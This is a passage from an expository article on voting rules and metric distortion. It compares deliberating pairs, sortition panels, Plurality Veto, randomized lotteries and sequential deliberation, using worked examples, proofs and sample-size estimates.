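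A group of three can also decide by majority vote, which a disagreeing pair can't. If every group did that, an option would win most groups exactly when most voters preferred it. The result would then match an ordinary majority vote, and the Copeland rule's distortion would again be 5.

### Why random pairs do worse than matched ones

Under the Copeland rule, the distortion is 4.414 with random pairs and 4 with matched ones.

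Random pairing wastes many conversations on voters who already agree. Half of all random pairs agree if the electorate splits evenly, and 82% agree if it splits 90–10.

Losing the individual votes does more harm, because a minority that gets its way in mixed pairs can then win the contest. It needs only 29.3% of the voters, because that share gives it a member in half of all random pairs ($1 - 0.707^2 = 0.5$).

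The worst case for random pairs uses this twice. A is at 0, B at 1 and C at 2 on a line, with 70.7% of the voters at B and 29.3% at C.

- **A against C:** Voters at B are equally far from both options. Half of all pairs consist of two such voters, and these pairs may all support A.
- **C against B:** Mixed pairs are tied and may all support C. Together with the pairs located at C, they make up the other half.
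- **B against A:** Everybody prefers B.

If the ties go this way, each option can win one contest, and a tie-break may elect A. The average distance is 1.293 to A and 0.293 to B, so A is 4.414 times as far away as B. With matching and $w = 1$, C gets at most 58.6 points against B's 70.7, so B wins both its contests and the Copeland rule elects it.

Matching opponents and using larger groups each help, but nobody has yet combined them. Munagala and colleagues list how to match opponents in groups of more than two as an open question.

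### Reasons to keep groups small

Under the averaging model, a group of 20 can add up its members' distances at least as well as a pair can. Goel and colleagues doubt this. They cite Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, in which people went along with a visibly wrong majority, and note that the effect begins in groups of about five. They also cite an article on business meetings in which Paul Axtell argues that conversation becomes less candid and participants avoid difficult topics when there are more than eight people.

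Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000), in *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, studied who influences whom in a discussion and found that talk in groups of five resembled a dialogue. According to *Dialogue vs Monologue*, a slide about the same experiments, people in these groups took shorter turns, interrupted more, and were most influenced by the members they interacted with most. In groups of ten, the dominant speaker had the most influence.

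A dominant speaker is a serious problem for the averaging model. If the group's answer is one person's preference, and speaking fluently has nothing to do with having more at stake, then an hour's discussion among ten people produces the equivalent of one ballot. These experiments give a good reason to avoid groups of ten, but they don't show that two is better than three, since their smallest groups had five members. The better argument for pairs over groups of three is probably that two people who disagree can't settle the matter by majority.

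### One large random body

Citizens' assemblies instead put all participants in one room. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) analyses a panel drawn at random from the population, and assumes that the panel chooses the option with the smallest total distance to its members.

With $m$ options, they prove that the expected social cost is at most $1 + r$ times the lowest possible if the panel has about

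$$\frac{12.5}{r^2}\,\ln\frac{144\,m}{r}$$

members, for $r$ up to 1. The size of the population does not appear in the formula.

| Number of options | Ratio of at most 2 | Ratio of at most 1.5 | Ratio of at most 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84 | 366 | 11,100 |
| 50 | 114 | 480 | 14,000 |
| 500 | 141 | 594 | 16,900 |

A hundred times as many options requires only 50 to 70% more people. For any option clearly worse than the best one, the chance that a random panel prefers it falls exponentially with the size of the panel. In the proof, these chances are added up over all the options, so the number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. Improving accuracy requires many more people, because halving $r$ roughly quadruples the size of the panel.

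The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 had 100 members (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025, *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*). For five options, the formula gives a panel of that size an expected ratio of about 1.92. No deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio that low from votes and pair outcomes, but 1.92 is an average over possible panels, and an unlucky draw can give a far worse ratio.

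Panels can also do better than the guarantee. Caragiannis and colleagues drew panels of up to 40 people from two population surveys and treated every respondent as a possible option. The average ratio fell quickly towards 1 as the panels grew. But they measured distance by characteristics such as sex, education and marital status, so the test provides little evidence about panels that disagree over policy.

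If every possible panel can have its own option, the distortion returns to almost 3, for the same reason as in the village where every pair had its own scheme. Brustle and colleagues show that having many options does no harm if voters and options lie in a space of few dimensions, because the necessary panel size then grows with the number of dimensions instead. Small groups that compare two named options avoid the problem, since the group size in Goel and colleagues' bounds doesn't depend on the number of options.

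The weak point is the assumption that 100 people will find the option that is best for the whole group. Brustle and colleagues point out that panel members may run out of time or behave strategically. Goel and colleagues expect a large body to split into small groups in practice, with a moderator combining their answers. Several online platforms already divide participants into groups of 3 to 15. If a large body is likely to split anyway, the organiser may as well plan the groups and choose the rule for combining their answers in advance.

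### How many conversations matching requires

In matching, each voter has up to one conversation per head-to-head contest. Five options make ten contests, and ten options make 45. This may be acceptable for a committee of 99. With five options, there would be at most 490 conversations, and at 15 minutes each, no member would spend more than two and a half hours talking. With ten options, some members would spend more than 11 hours.

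For a city, Munagala and colleagues replace the full matching with a sample. For each contest, the organiser does the following:

1. Draw $T$ voters at random.
2. Ask each of them which of the two options they prefer.
3. Pair voters from opposite sides at random until the smaller side runs out, and record which option each pair supports.
4. Calculate each option's share of the points as if the sample were the whole electorate.

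The organiser then applies the weighted uncovered set to these shares, using the same threshold and deliberation weight as before. The pairing must be random because different matchings can give different counts. The sample estimates the average over all maximum matchings, and the guarantee of 3 also holds for that average.

Munagala and colleagues prove that a sample of

$$T = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{m}{\delta}\right)$$

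voters per contest keeps every share within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. A country needs no larger a sample than a town.

The $O$ hides a constant, which makes a large difference here. The proof's main bound concerns the pairs that support A, counted as a share of the sample. Given how the sample splits, the chance that this share is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2T/9}$. Suppose there are five options and the organiser accepts an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure. Spreading that 5% over ten contests leaves 0.5% for each, so

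$$T = \frac{9}{0.05^2}\ln\frac{2}{0.005} \approx 21{,}600.$$

Ten contests would take 216,000 voters, more than many cities have.

Ordinary sampling error gives a much smaller sample size. The proof allows for a change in one pair to alter three outcomes, all in the same direction. In a large electorate, though, the sampled pairs are practically independent, like respondents in a poll. There are at most $T/2$ pairs, so the standard error of A's pair wins, as a share of the sample, is at most $0.354/\sqrt{T}$. A failure chance of 0.5% corresponds to 2.81 standard errors, and keeping that within 0.05 takes about 400 voters, less than a fiftieth of the proof's figure.

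An option's share of the points also depends on the individual votes in the sample. Allowing for sampling error in those votes raises the requirement to about 900 voters per contest in the worst case. Five options make ten contests, which require 9,000 voters and at most 4,500 conversations. In a city of 100,000, more than nine in ten residents would receive no invitation, and about one in 250 would receive more than one.

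With ten options, the organiser would need about 1,200 voters for each contest and 55,000 in total. Each sample stays small because of the logarithm, but the total is large because the number of contests grows with the square of the number of options.

### How accurate the shares need to be

Ye proves that an error of $\eta$ in the shares raises the distortion from 3 to at most $3 + K\eta$, for small enough $\eta$. The proof does not give a value for the constant $K$, but an example shows that $K$ is not small.

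In an example with 100 voters, 42 are just on A's side of the midpoint between A and B, and 58 are at B. Every pair supports B. A gets 42 of 130.7 points, or 32.1%, which is 4.5 percentage points too few to pass the direct test. A sampling error of that size could let A pass, though A's social cost is almost 3.8 times B's, so an error of five points is too large for an organiser who cares about the guarantee of 3. With an error of at most one point, the ratio in examples of this kind reaches only about 3.15, but the sample has to be 25 times as large as for five points. The proof's 21,600 voters per contest would happen to keep the error to about one point in practice.

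One way to reduce the number of people needed is to use the same sample for every contest. This works because the calculation adds up the chances of failure, which is valid even if the samples overlap. With five options and an error of five points, 900 people having up to ten conversations each could replace 9,000 people having at most one.

If the organiser is holding an election anyway, it is better to take the individual votes from the ballots of the whole electorate, so that only the pair outcomes need a sample. Pairs control at most about 27% of the points in a contest, so errors in estimating their outcomes have a limited effect on the shares. With five options, about 57 conversations per contest would keep the error in the shares to five percentage points, and about 1,400 would keep it to one.

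Random groups of three can take even less of people's time. Under averaging, about 790 groups, or 2,400 people, could keep the error to five points in all ten contests by each ranking the whole list once. Under random choice, Goel and colleagues define an answer only for a single contest. They split the contests into rounds in which no option appears twice, and give each round its own groups. Five options need five rounds of two contests, which raises the number of groups to about 3,900.

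All these figures assume that the people the organiser invites take part. If firm supporters of B accept invitations more often than mild ones, B will win too many conversations, and a larger sample will make the result more precise without removing this bias. The organiser can check for this by asking everyone, when inviting them, how much the choice matters to them, and comparing the answers of those who come with the answers of those who decline.

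## Checking whether the conversations are worth holding

A strong objection to recruiting and pairing voters is that it takes a lot of people's time, even though rules that use full rankings already guarantee a distortion of 3 without any conversations. That guarantee also doesn't depend on the averaging model, so the organiser doesn't have to trust Carol and Dan to weigh their preferences correctly.

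The objection doesn't apply when there are only two options, because a ranking of two options is just a vote, and conversations lower the best guarantee from 3 to 2. With more than two options, the organiser needs a reason to prefer conversations to ballots.

### A veto for every voter

The simplest rule with distortion 3 is probably the one that Kizilkaya and Kempe introduced in *Plurality Veto* (2022):

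1. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first.
2. The voters take turns. Each removes a point from the option they like least among those that still have points.
3. The option that loses its last point last is the winner.

Suppose five voters rank three sites for a library.

| Voter | Ranking | Removes a point from | Points left for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 2, 1, 2 |
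| 1 | A, B, C | C | 2, 1, 1 |
| 2 | A, B, C | C | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | B, C, A | A | 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | C, B, A | A | 0, 1, 0 |
| 5 | C, B, A | B | 0, 0, 0 |

B wins despite having the fewest first-place votes. This seems sensible, since B also beats each of the other sites by 3 votes to 2.

The order of the voters can change the winner, though. If voters 3, 4 and 5 go first, A has no points left by the time voter 5 chooses between B and C. Voter 5 prefers C and removes B's only point, so C wins. A later version by Kizilkaya and Kempe avoids this by having all voters remove points simultaneously at the same steady rate. On these ballots it elects B.

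### Why the vetoes limit the loss

Each veto links the voter who casts it to the voter whose first-choice point it removes. Every voter casts one veto and supplies one point, so every voter appears exactly once in each role. A voter may be linked to themselves.

Suppose W wins, and voter $v$ removes a point that voter $u$ gave to their favourite, $F_u$. W still had points at that moment, so $v$ must like W at least as much as $F_u$. Let O be the best option. The triangle inequality, applied to the route from $v$ to O to $u$ to $F_u$, gives

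$$d(v,W)\le d(v,F_u)\le d(v,O)+d(O,u)+d(u,F_u)\le d(v,O)+2\,d(u,O).$$

The last step holds because $u$ is at least as close to their favourite as to O. Summing over all the links counts each voter once as $v$ and once as $u$, so the social cost of W is at most $1+2=3$ times that of O.

Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020) had already used such links in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* to prove that a distortion of 3 is achievable. An option passes their test if every voter can be linked to a different voter whose favourite they like no more than that option. Munagala and Wang had proposed a less demanding condition that also implies a distortion of 3, but they could not show that some option always meets it. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved that at least one option always passes the stricter test. Plurality Veto makes this easy to see because its vetoes supply the links.

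In the library example, site A fails. Voters 3, 4 and 5 rank it last, so each of them needs a link to someone whose favourite is A, and there are only two such voters. B and C both pass.

C may be a poor choice even though it passes. For example, A, B and C could be at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with voters 1 and 2 at 0.5, voter 3 at 1, and voters 4 and 5 at 1.5. These positions fit the ballots if ties are broken the right way. The voters' total distance is 5 to C and 2 to B, so C's total is 2.5 times B's.

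### Comparing the effort

A full ranking of ten options contains about as much information as 22 yes-or-no answers, while a favourite and one veto together contain only about as much as seven. But in Plurality Veto, each voter must know which options earlier voters removed. A committee could do this in person, but a city would have to collect full rankings and use a computer to cast the vetoes.

Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026), in *Tree Plurality Veto*, describe a compromise that takes $r$ rounds of voting and guarantees a distortion of $2r-1$. With 16 options and three rounds, it works like this:

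- Everyone names a favourite, and the organiser divides the options into four groups of four.
- Each voter ranks the four options in the group that contains their favourite, and Plurality Veto picks a winner from each group.
- Everyone ranks the four winners, and Plurality Veto picks one of them.

Nobody has to rank more than four options at a time, but the guarantee weakens from 3 to 5, which is no better than the Copeland rule achieves with votes alone.

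In the sampled version of matching, most residents of a large city do nothing, and someone in the sample may only have to compare two options and have one conversation. Chen and colleagues show that no deterministic procedure can save this much effort. To guarantee any fixed distortion, the information it must collect grows in proportion to the electorate, even when there are only two options. Sampling avoids this requirement but has a small chance of failure.

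An organiser can also ask a random sample of voters for full rankings and apply Plurality Veto to them. The winner passes the matching test within the sample but may narrowly fail it in the whole electorate. With five options, testing every possible winner takes 75 comparisons, each between two shares of the voters for one set of rival options. With about 6,000 rankings, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the electorate is left without links.

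A voter without a link adds at most the distance between W and O to the loss. That distance is no more than the sum of the two options' average costs, so the ratio is at most

$$\frac{3+0.05}{1-0.05}\approx 3.21.$$

If ranking five options takes two minutes, 6,000 rankings take 200 hours. The sampled matching method needed up to 4,500 conversations for five options. If each conversation takes two people 15 minutes, that is up to 2,250 hours of their time. With its error of five percentage points, the method could also select an option with almost 3.8 times the best option's cost. For a short list, rankings take much less time and have the better guarantee.

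Longer lists are harder to rank, which is Ye's main argument for asking about two options at a time. But 50 options make 1,225 contests, and sampling about 1,900 voters for each would take more than two million participants. The organiser would have to shorten such a list before holding any conversations. It is therefore hard to justify conversations by the worst-case guarantee alone unless there are only two options.

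### Choosing the winner by lottery

Rankings can do even better if the organiser picks the winner by lottery. With two options, a lottery lowers the best guarantee from 3 to an average of 2, as explained earlier. If the votes are evenly split, that lottery is a coin flip.

With more options, no lottery can guarantee an average below about 2.1126, as Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved in *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice* (2021). For several years nobody found a lottery with a general guarantee clearly below 3. A rule in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) achieved 2.753, the best known guarantee until August 2026.

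Ye (2026), in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, then reached 2.5 with a much simpler rule. Frank proved the same bound independently in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026). The rule flips a coin to choose between two lotteries:

- **The maximal lottery** sets the options' chances so that no rival is too popular. If a random voter compares any rival with the option drawn, they prefer the rival with probability at most one half.
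- **The veto lottery** runs the simultaneous version of Plurality Veto and gives each option a chance proportional to its average score during the process.

In the library example, the maximal lottery always elects B, which beats both other sites. The veto lottery gives A, B and C chances of 26.7%, 34.8% and 38.5%. The combined chances are 13.3%, 67.4% and 19.3%.

The two lotteries have different weaknesses. The proof considers every possible cut-off distance $t$. Let $r$ be the share of voters who rank some option above another that is closer to the best option by more than $t$. When $r$ is small, most voters agree roughly on which options are bad. On the scale that the proof uses, the loss at that cut-off is at most $r^2$ for the veto lottery and at most the smaller of $r$ and ½ for the maximal lottery. The combined loss is therefore at most

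$$\frac{r^2+\min(r,\tfrac12)}{2}\le\frac34\,r.$$

A loss of at most $\gamma r$ at every cut-off implies a distortion of at most $1+2\gamma$, which is 2.5 here. The veto lottery does well when voters mostly agree, and the maximal lottery limits the loss when they don't. Ye also proves that changing the proportions, or weighting the stages of the veto process differently, cannot improve the bound.

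The best current rules strengthen the condition behind the maximal lottery. In a *stable k-lottery*, a random voter prefers any given rival to the best of $k$ separate draws with probability at most $1/(k+1)$. The organiser still elects the result of a single draw. Cai and colleagues prove that $k=2$ gives a distortion of 7/3. This rule needs only the share of voters who like each option best in every set of three, rather than full rankings. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, lowers the distortion to 2.1441 by letting $k$ vary at random among 1, 2, 9 and 10. A further generalisation by Cai and colleagues lowers it to 2.1248, so there is little left to gain from better lotteries. Much of this progress came from AI models. Shah obtained the proofs with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the main ideas in Cai and colleagues' analysis came from that model and GPT-6 Astra.

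*Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (2026) shows that a lottery between two well-chosen options is enough to get metric distortion below 3. This would be easier to explain to the public than a lottery over the whole list.

### Why an average is a weaker promise

When one of two evenly supported options costs three times as much as the other, choosing by coin flip gives an average cost ratio of 2. The coin flip keeps the costlier option from being certain to win, but still elects it half the time.

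A lottery that averages 2.1248 times the lowest cost could have a 56% chance of electing an option at three times the lowest cost, or a 1% chance of electing one at 113 times the lowest cost, if it otherwise elects the best option. A deterministic rule that guarantees at most three times the lowest cost rules out the second possibility.

Abramowitz and colleagues also point out that an organiser cannot run a random procedure several times and keep the best answer, as one can in many computing problems, because nobody can observe the social cost of a winner, even after the draw. For a single important decision, 2.1248 on average is therefore not clearly better than 3 with certainty. Comparing lotteries with lotteries is fairer, and for two options, pair outcomes lower the best average from 2 to about 1.52.

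### Asking about strength directly

The organiser could also ask people how strongly they feel instead of having them talk. Abramowitz and colleagues studied a yes-or-no question about strength, which gives a distortion of 1.83 with two options. With more options, their bound is the square of that figure, about 3.34.

So the strength question has a better guarantee than pair outcomes for two options, and a worse one for longer lists. The result for longer lists may change, because Abramowitz and colleagues believed they could improve their bound with methods like those behind the weighted uncovered set. If voters could report exact ratios, the bound would be 2 for any number of options.

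In an even simpler version, the organiser tells voters to abstain unless they like one option at least twice as much as the other, and then counts the votes. With two options this has distortion 2, the same as the matching procedure. In the first version of Ye's committee, the 50 mild supporters of X would abstain and Y would win by 49 to 0. In the second version, the supporters of Y would abstain and X would win by 50 to 0.

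All this assumes voters can judge the threshold and will answer truthfully. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that signs of strong feeling are often believable because people give up time, money or reputation to show them. Ticking a box on a ballot requires no such sacrifice, so that argument gives little support to this kind of question.

In the ballots of Abbaszadeh and colleagues, voters rank every option and also show preference strength by marking each place where the next option is much farther from them than the one above it. Suppose "much farther" means at least three times as far, and every voter's first mark comes right after their second choice. The rule then gives two-thirds of each voter's point to their first choice and one-third to their second, and elects an option that passes a matching test based on these points. This guarantees a distortion of at most 7/3. If every voter's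 first mark comes after their third choice instead, the guarantee is at most 2.8.

On a long list, voters may have nothing to mark. Each option could be almost three times as far away as the one before, so five steps could multiply the distance by up to 243 without any single step being large enough to mark. No deterministic rule using this threshold can therefore guarantee less than 2.98 with ten options. A lower threshold would help, but voters would have to make finer judgements.

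### Adding conversations to full rankings

Rankings and pair outcomes contain different information, so a rule that uses both might beat 3. In *The Power of Two*, Ye tries this with a stricter matching test. Voter $v$ may be linked to voter $u$ only if the two of them, as a pair, would also support W over $u$'s favourite. To apply this test, the organiser would have to know what every possible pair of voters would choose.

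If an option W passes this test, its distortion is at most 2. Under the averaging model, each link gives

$$d(v,W)+d(u,W)\le d(v,F_u)+d(u,F_u)\le d(v,O)+3\,d(u,O).$$

Adding up the links gives twice the social cost of W on the left and four times that of O on the right.

Sometimes no option passes. Suppose three villages each lie 1 km from a crossroads, so any two are 2 km apart, and each has one voter and one proposed site. For the first village's site to pass, someone must be linked to the voter in the second village. The first village's voter can be, because the pair's total distance is 2 km to either village's site. The third village's voter cannot, because that pair's total distance would be 4 km to the first site and only 2 km to the second. By the same reasoning, only the first village's voter can be linked to the voter in the third village. One voter cannot be linked to both, so the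 site fails. The other two sites fail for the same reason, even though all three have the same social cost and are therefore all best options.

Ye then tries electing the option that comes closest to passing. A link gets a penalty of 0 if it meets both conditions, 1 if it meets only the ranking condition, and 2 if it fails the ranking condition. For each option, the rule finds the complete set of links with the lowest total penalty. It then elects the option with the lowest total.

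With two options, this rule has distortion 7/3. Ye's formulas show that it amounts to giving each option a point for every vote and half a point for every pair win, with partners chosen as favourably as possible for that option. Giving each pair outcome a full point, as the matching procedure does, guarantees a distortion of at most 2.

With many options, the distortion returns to 3. Suppose 30 villages, each with one voter and one site, lie 1 km from a crossroads, and a town with 11 voters and one site lies 100 km from it. The links total 38 for the town and 39 for any village site, so the rule elects the town, which has the lower total. The voters' total distance to the town's site is 3,030 km, against 1,169 km for any village site. The ratio is 2.59, and it approaches 3 as the number of villages and the distance to the town grow. The rule goes wrong because it depends on how many tests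 an option fails, not on how far the voters would have to travel.

Ye stresses that these failures rule out only this approach. A more modest combination is to use the rankings to shortlist options and hold conversations only about those. In the library example, B and C pass the original matching test. With the voters at the positions given above, every pair that disagrees about B and C supports B, so B wins.

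The shortlist keeps the guarantee of 3 even if the conversations go badly, because the theorem covers every option that passes the matching test. If two options pass and the pairs follow the averaging model, the winner's cost is also at most twice the other finalist's. But the shortlist would not help Ye's committee. With two options, only the majority's choice passes, so Y would be eliminated before anyone could explain how much it mattered.

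### Information, effort and guarantees

The table gives the lowest distortion proved for each kind of information discussed here. The 3.83 for head-to-head votes is Lin and Wang's bound, which improves on Charikar and colleagues' 3.93. Every bound assumes that voters answer truthfully, and those that use pair outcomes also assume the averaging model.

| What the organiser collects | What a participant does | Two options | Any number of options |
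|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head votes | Compares two options at a time | 3 | 3.83 |
| Head-to-head votes and pair outcomes | Compares two options and may discuss them with one person | 2 | 3 |
| Full rankings | Ranks the whole list | 3 | 3 |
| Full rankings, with a lottery | Ranks the whole list | 2 on average | 2.1248 on average |
| Head-to-head votes with a yes-or-no question about strength | Compares two options and judges whether one is 2.41 times as far away | 1.83 | 3.34 |
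| Head-to-head votes with exact relative strengths | Compares two options and gives a ratio | 1.41 | 2 |
| Full rankings with large gaps marked | Ranks the whole list and marks every large gap | 1.83 | 2.33 if everyone's first mark follows their second choice and the threshold is three times; close to 3 for some long lists |
| Full rankings and all pair outcomes, using Ye's repaired test | Ranks the whole list and talks with every other voter | 2.33 | 3 |

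## Letting pairs propose compromises one after another

All the methods so far need a list of options before anyone talks, but the best option may be one that nobody has listed yet. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a university administrator with millions of dollars to spend on the campus. If she asks students for their favourite projects, they may say "new gym", "new library" and "new student centre". Two students who talk might agree instead on new gym equipment, a remodelled dining hall and some scholarships, a package that would not have been on the ballot.

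Their method, *sequential deliberation*, has four steps:

1. Take one voter's ideal outcome as the first proposal.
2. Draw two voters at random and ask them to agree on a new proposal. If they can't agree, the current one stands.
3. Give the result to another random pair, who do the same.
4. Stop after a number of rounds fixed in advance, and adopt the last result.

### Bargaining with a fallback

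To predict what a pair will agree on, Fain and colleagues use John Nash's theory of two-person bargaining. If the two fail to agree, both get a known *fallback*, here the current proposal. Each person's gain from a deal is how much closer it is to their ideal than the fallback is. Nash required that no other deal be better for both people, and that the solution treat the two alike. The chosen deal should also stay the same if either person measures their gains in different units, or if deals they would not have chosen are removed. Only one solution meets these requirements. Among the deals that leave neither person worse off than the fallback, it picks the one that maximises the product of the two gains.

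Suppose a town is deciding how many hours a week to open its library, and five voters want 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 hours. The current proposal is 60, and the voters who want 20 and 40 are paired. Moving to 40 brings each of them 20 hours closer to what they want, so the product of their gains is 400. At 30 hours, the gains would be 30 and 10, and the product only 300. So they settle on 40, the middle of 20, 40 and 60. On a line, the bargain is always the middle one of the two ideal points and the fallback.

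| Round | Fallback | What the pair wants | Result | Five voters' total distance to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 60 | 125 |
| 1 | 60 | 20 and 40 | 40 | 65 |
| 2 | 40 | 25 and 30 | 30 | 55 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 and 60 | 30 | 55 |

In the third round, any move would make one of the two worse off, so the proposal stays at 30, which has the lowest possible total distance. The town was a little lucky, because if the last pair had wanted 40 and 60, the result would have been 40. After many rounds, the chance of stopping at 30 is about 38%, compared with about 25% each for 25 and 40, and 6% each for 20 and 60. The average total distance is 64, or 1.16 times the lowest.

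These pairs behave differently from pairs under the averaging model because Nash's solution ignores units. A voter who minds every hour ten times as much as their partner gets no extra weight. The conversation helps the pair find a compromise, but it doesn't reveal who has more at stake.

The fallback is important in sequential deliberation because it serves as a third opinion, left by earlier pairs. Without one, two people with equal standing cannot tell which of them is the outlier. Goel and Lee (2016), in *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making*, studied an earlier design in which small groups repeatedly hand their votes to a representative. They proved that groups of three can come as close as desired to the best outcome in a large electorate, but that groups of two cannot, even when opinions lie on a line, if the pairs' decisions satisfy some natural conditions.

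Larger groups don't bargain well in this model. Fain and colleagues show that if voters were spread along a line, with some at each end, and all bargained at once, the fallback would never move, because any change would hurt somebody.

### Lines, grids and other median graphs

The middle of three points can also be defined in some spaces with more than one dimension. On a street grid, for example, the corners (1, 5), (4, 2) and (6, 3) have a middle value of 4 in the first coordinate and 3 in the second. The corner (4, 3) is the only one that lies on a shortest walking route between every pair of these corners.

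A *median graph* is a network of options in which every three options have exactly one such meeting point. Lines, grids and trees are median graphs. A list of yes-or-no decisions also forms one if the distance between two packages is the number of decisions on which they differ. The median of three packages then follows the majority on each decision. Three options that are all one step apart do not form a median graph, because no option lies between every two of them.

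Goel and Lee suggest ice cream as an example, with sweetness along one side of a grid and fat along the other. The grid fits people whose taste for sweetness doesn't depend on the amount of fat. Many real decisions lack this independence, as when a voter may want a car park only if the town also builds a swimming pool.

Fain and colleagues prove that in any median graph, a bargaining pair settles on the median of their two ideal points and the fallback. The proof assumes that when several deals have the same product of gains, the pair takes the one nearest the fallback.

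### Where the bound of 1.208 comes from

After many rounds, sequential deliberation on a median graph has an expected social cost of at most 1.208 times the lowest possible. The lecture notes *Sequential Deliberation* (Sheng, 2020) give a simple version of the proof for a line.

Cut the line anywhere between two voters. Let $z$ be the share of voters on the smaller side. In each round, one of three things can happen:

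- Both members of the pair are on the smaller side, with probability $z^2$, and the proposal moves there or stays there.
- Both are on the larger side, with probability $(1-z)^2$, and the proposal ends up there.
- They are on opposite sides, and the proposal stays on whichever side it was.

Only pairs who agree about the cut can move the proposal across it. In the long run, the proposal is therefore on the smaller side with probability

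$$\frac{z^2}{z^2+(1-z)^2}.$$

This is the same lottery that Anshelevich and Postl used for two options, with chances proportional to the squares of the votes.

A voter's distance to the proposal is the total length of the gaps between them, so the social cost can be added up one gap at a time. The best point on the line is on the larger side of every cut, and a share $z$ of the voters have to cross. Under sequential deliberation, the expected share that has to cross is $z(1-z)/(z^2+(1-z)^2)$. The ratio is

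$$\frac{1-z}{z^2+(1-z)^2},$$

which is highest at $z = 1-1/\sqrt2$, or about 29.3%, where it equals $(1+\sqrt2)/2 \approx 1.207$. Since no cut has a higher ratio, neither does the total.

For other median graphs, Fain and colleagues describe every option by a string of yes-or-no answers, preserving all distances. Each answer then serves as a cut.

The first proposal's influence fades quickly. After $t$ rounds the bound is $1.208 + 6/2^t$, which is below 1.22 after nine rounds, however large the electorate. Nine rounds take nine conversations and at most 19 people (including the person whose ideal was the first proposal), far fewer than sampled matching needs.

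Several rounds of bargaining are worthwhile because one round can't guarantee distortion below 1.316 on every median graph. One round can still improve on methods that have to choose some voter's ideal point, which have distortion at least 2 on median graphs. On a star-shaped map, where every voter lives at the end of a separate road from a crossroads, the crossroads is the best choice, and the voters' total distance to any one home is almost twice as large. A single round finds the crossroads if it involves three different homes.

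The guarantee cannot fall below 1.125, however many rounds there are. Suppose there are thousands of yes-or-no items, each wanted by a random quarter of the voters. The best package contains none of them. But any two voters both want about one item in 16, and a bargain between them always includes those items, even though three-quarters of voters oppose each one.

### Why it can't be compared with the bound of 3

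The 1.208 for sequential deliberation and the 3 for the matching method measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that sequential deliberation is far better.

The distortion of 3 holds for all distances, while 1.208 holds only on median graphs. Without that restriction, sequential deliberation also has a distortion of 3. The worst case resembles the village in which every pair had a private scheme, because every round ends with one of those schemes and never with the park.

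On median graphs, ordinary voting would do better than either number if the organiser could put every option on the ballot. Fain and colleagues cite earlier results that such a space always has an option that no other option beats head to head, and that this option has the lowest social cost. Head-to-head votes would therefore have distortion 1. Letting pairs propose compromises gives the higher figure of 1.208, but it doesn't require the organiser to know the options.

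Pairs who bargain can also invent compromises, while pairs who talk under the method of Munagala and colleagues must choose one of two options without changing it. A guarantee about the best option on a fixed list doesn't cover better options that nobody listed.

The figure of 1.208 is an average over random draws, while 3 is a ceiling on every outcome. Still, sequential deliberation is less likely than some lotteries to produce a very costly result. Fain and colleagues report (without giving the proof) that on median graphs the average of the squared social cost is at most three times the square of the lowest cost, so the chance of a result at least ten times as costly as the best is at most 3%. If 1% of voters are at one end of a line and the rest at the other, adopting a random voter's ideal makes the costly mistake of choosing the minority's end once in 100 draws, compared with about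 once in 9,800 for sequential deliberation.

### Efficient results and honest reports

Although each bargain only has to suit the two people who make it, Fain and colleagues prove that the final result is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other option is better for some voter and worse for none. The proof assumes that the options form a median graph and that the first proposal is some voter's ideal point.

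Without the condition on the first proposal, the process can end with an outcome that is worse for one voter and no better for the others. Suppose three voters each want only one thing in a park. The first wants a bench, the second a fountain, and the third a playground. A planner starts the process with a proposal for all three. The first two voters meet and drop the playground. Building nothing would suit them just as well, but the model assumes they stay near the fallback. If the process stops there, the third voter gets a bench and a fountain they didn't want, and no playground. An empty park would be better for the third voter and no worse for the others. The same pair would have agreed on the empty park if the process had started from the third voter's ideal.

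The result on honesty has more conditions. Instead of bargaining openly, both voters report an ideal point, and a platform calculates the median of those two points and the fallback. If the options form a median graph and each voter wants to minimise their expected distance to the final outcome, truthful reporting by everyone is a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, meaning that no voter can gain by lying at any stage, whatever has happened before, as long as all the others report truthfully from then on. This is weaker than strategyproofness, which would require honesty to be the best choice whatever the others do.

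The library example shows why exaggerating doesn't help a voter. With a fallback of 60 hours, the voters who want 20 and 40 get 40, the middle of the three numbers. If the first voter claims to want 0, the middle number is still 40. If pairs split the difference instead, the same lie would move the result from 30 to 20.

This theorem does not cover two people who haggle face to face. One of them can pretend to prefer the fallback, or can have more patience than the other. Nash's solution does emerge from a game in which two people take turns making offers, with some chance at each turn that talks break down for good, but a 15-minute conversation in a community hall may not resemble that game.

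Uneven bargaining can make the outcome noticeably worse. Dharan, Guru and Sun (2023), in *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining*, simulated 300 voters in three random clusters on a line, with ten rounds of bargaining and 1,000 runs for each kind of behaviour. The mean distortion was 1.16 when pairs followed Nash's solution and 1.24 when the more selfish member pulled the result towards their own ideal. In the uneven case, rounds after the first barely helped. The pull averaged about a tenth of the line's length, which is large compared with the clusters, so a milder imbalance would presumably do less harm. When, after bargaining, the two members' views moved towards each other and towards the fallback, the mean was 1.17. So few voters took part that their changes of mind hardly affected the electorate.

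### When the current proposal pulls people towards it

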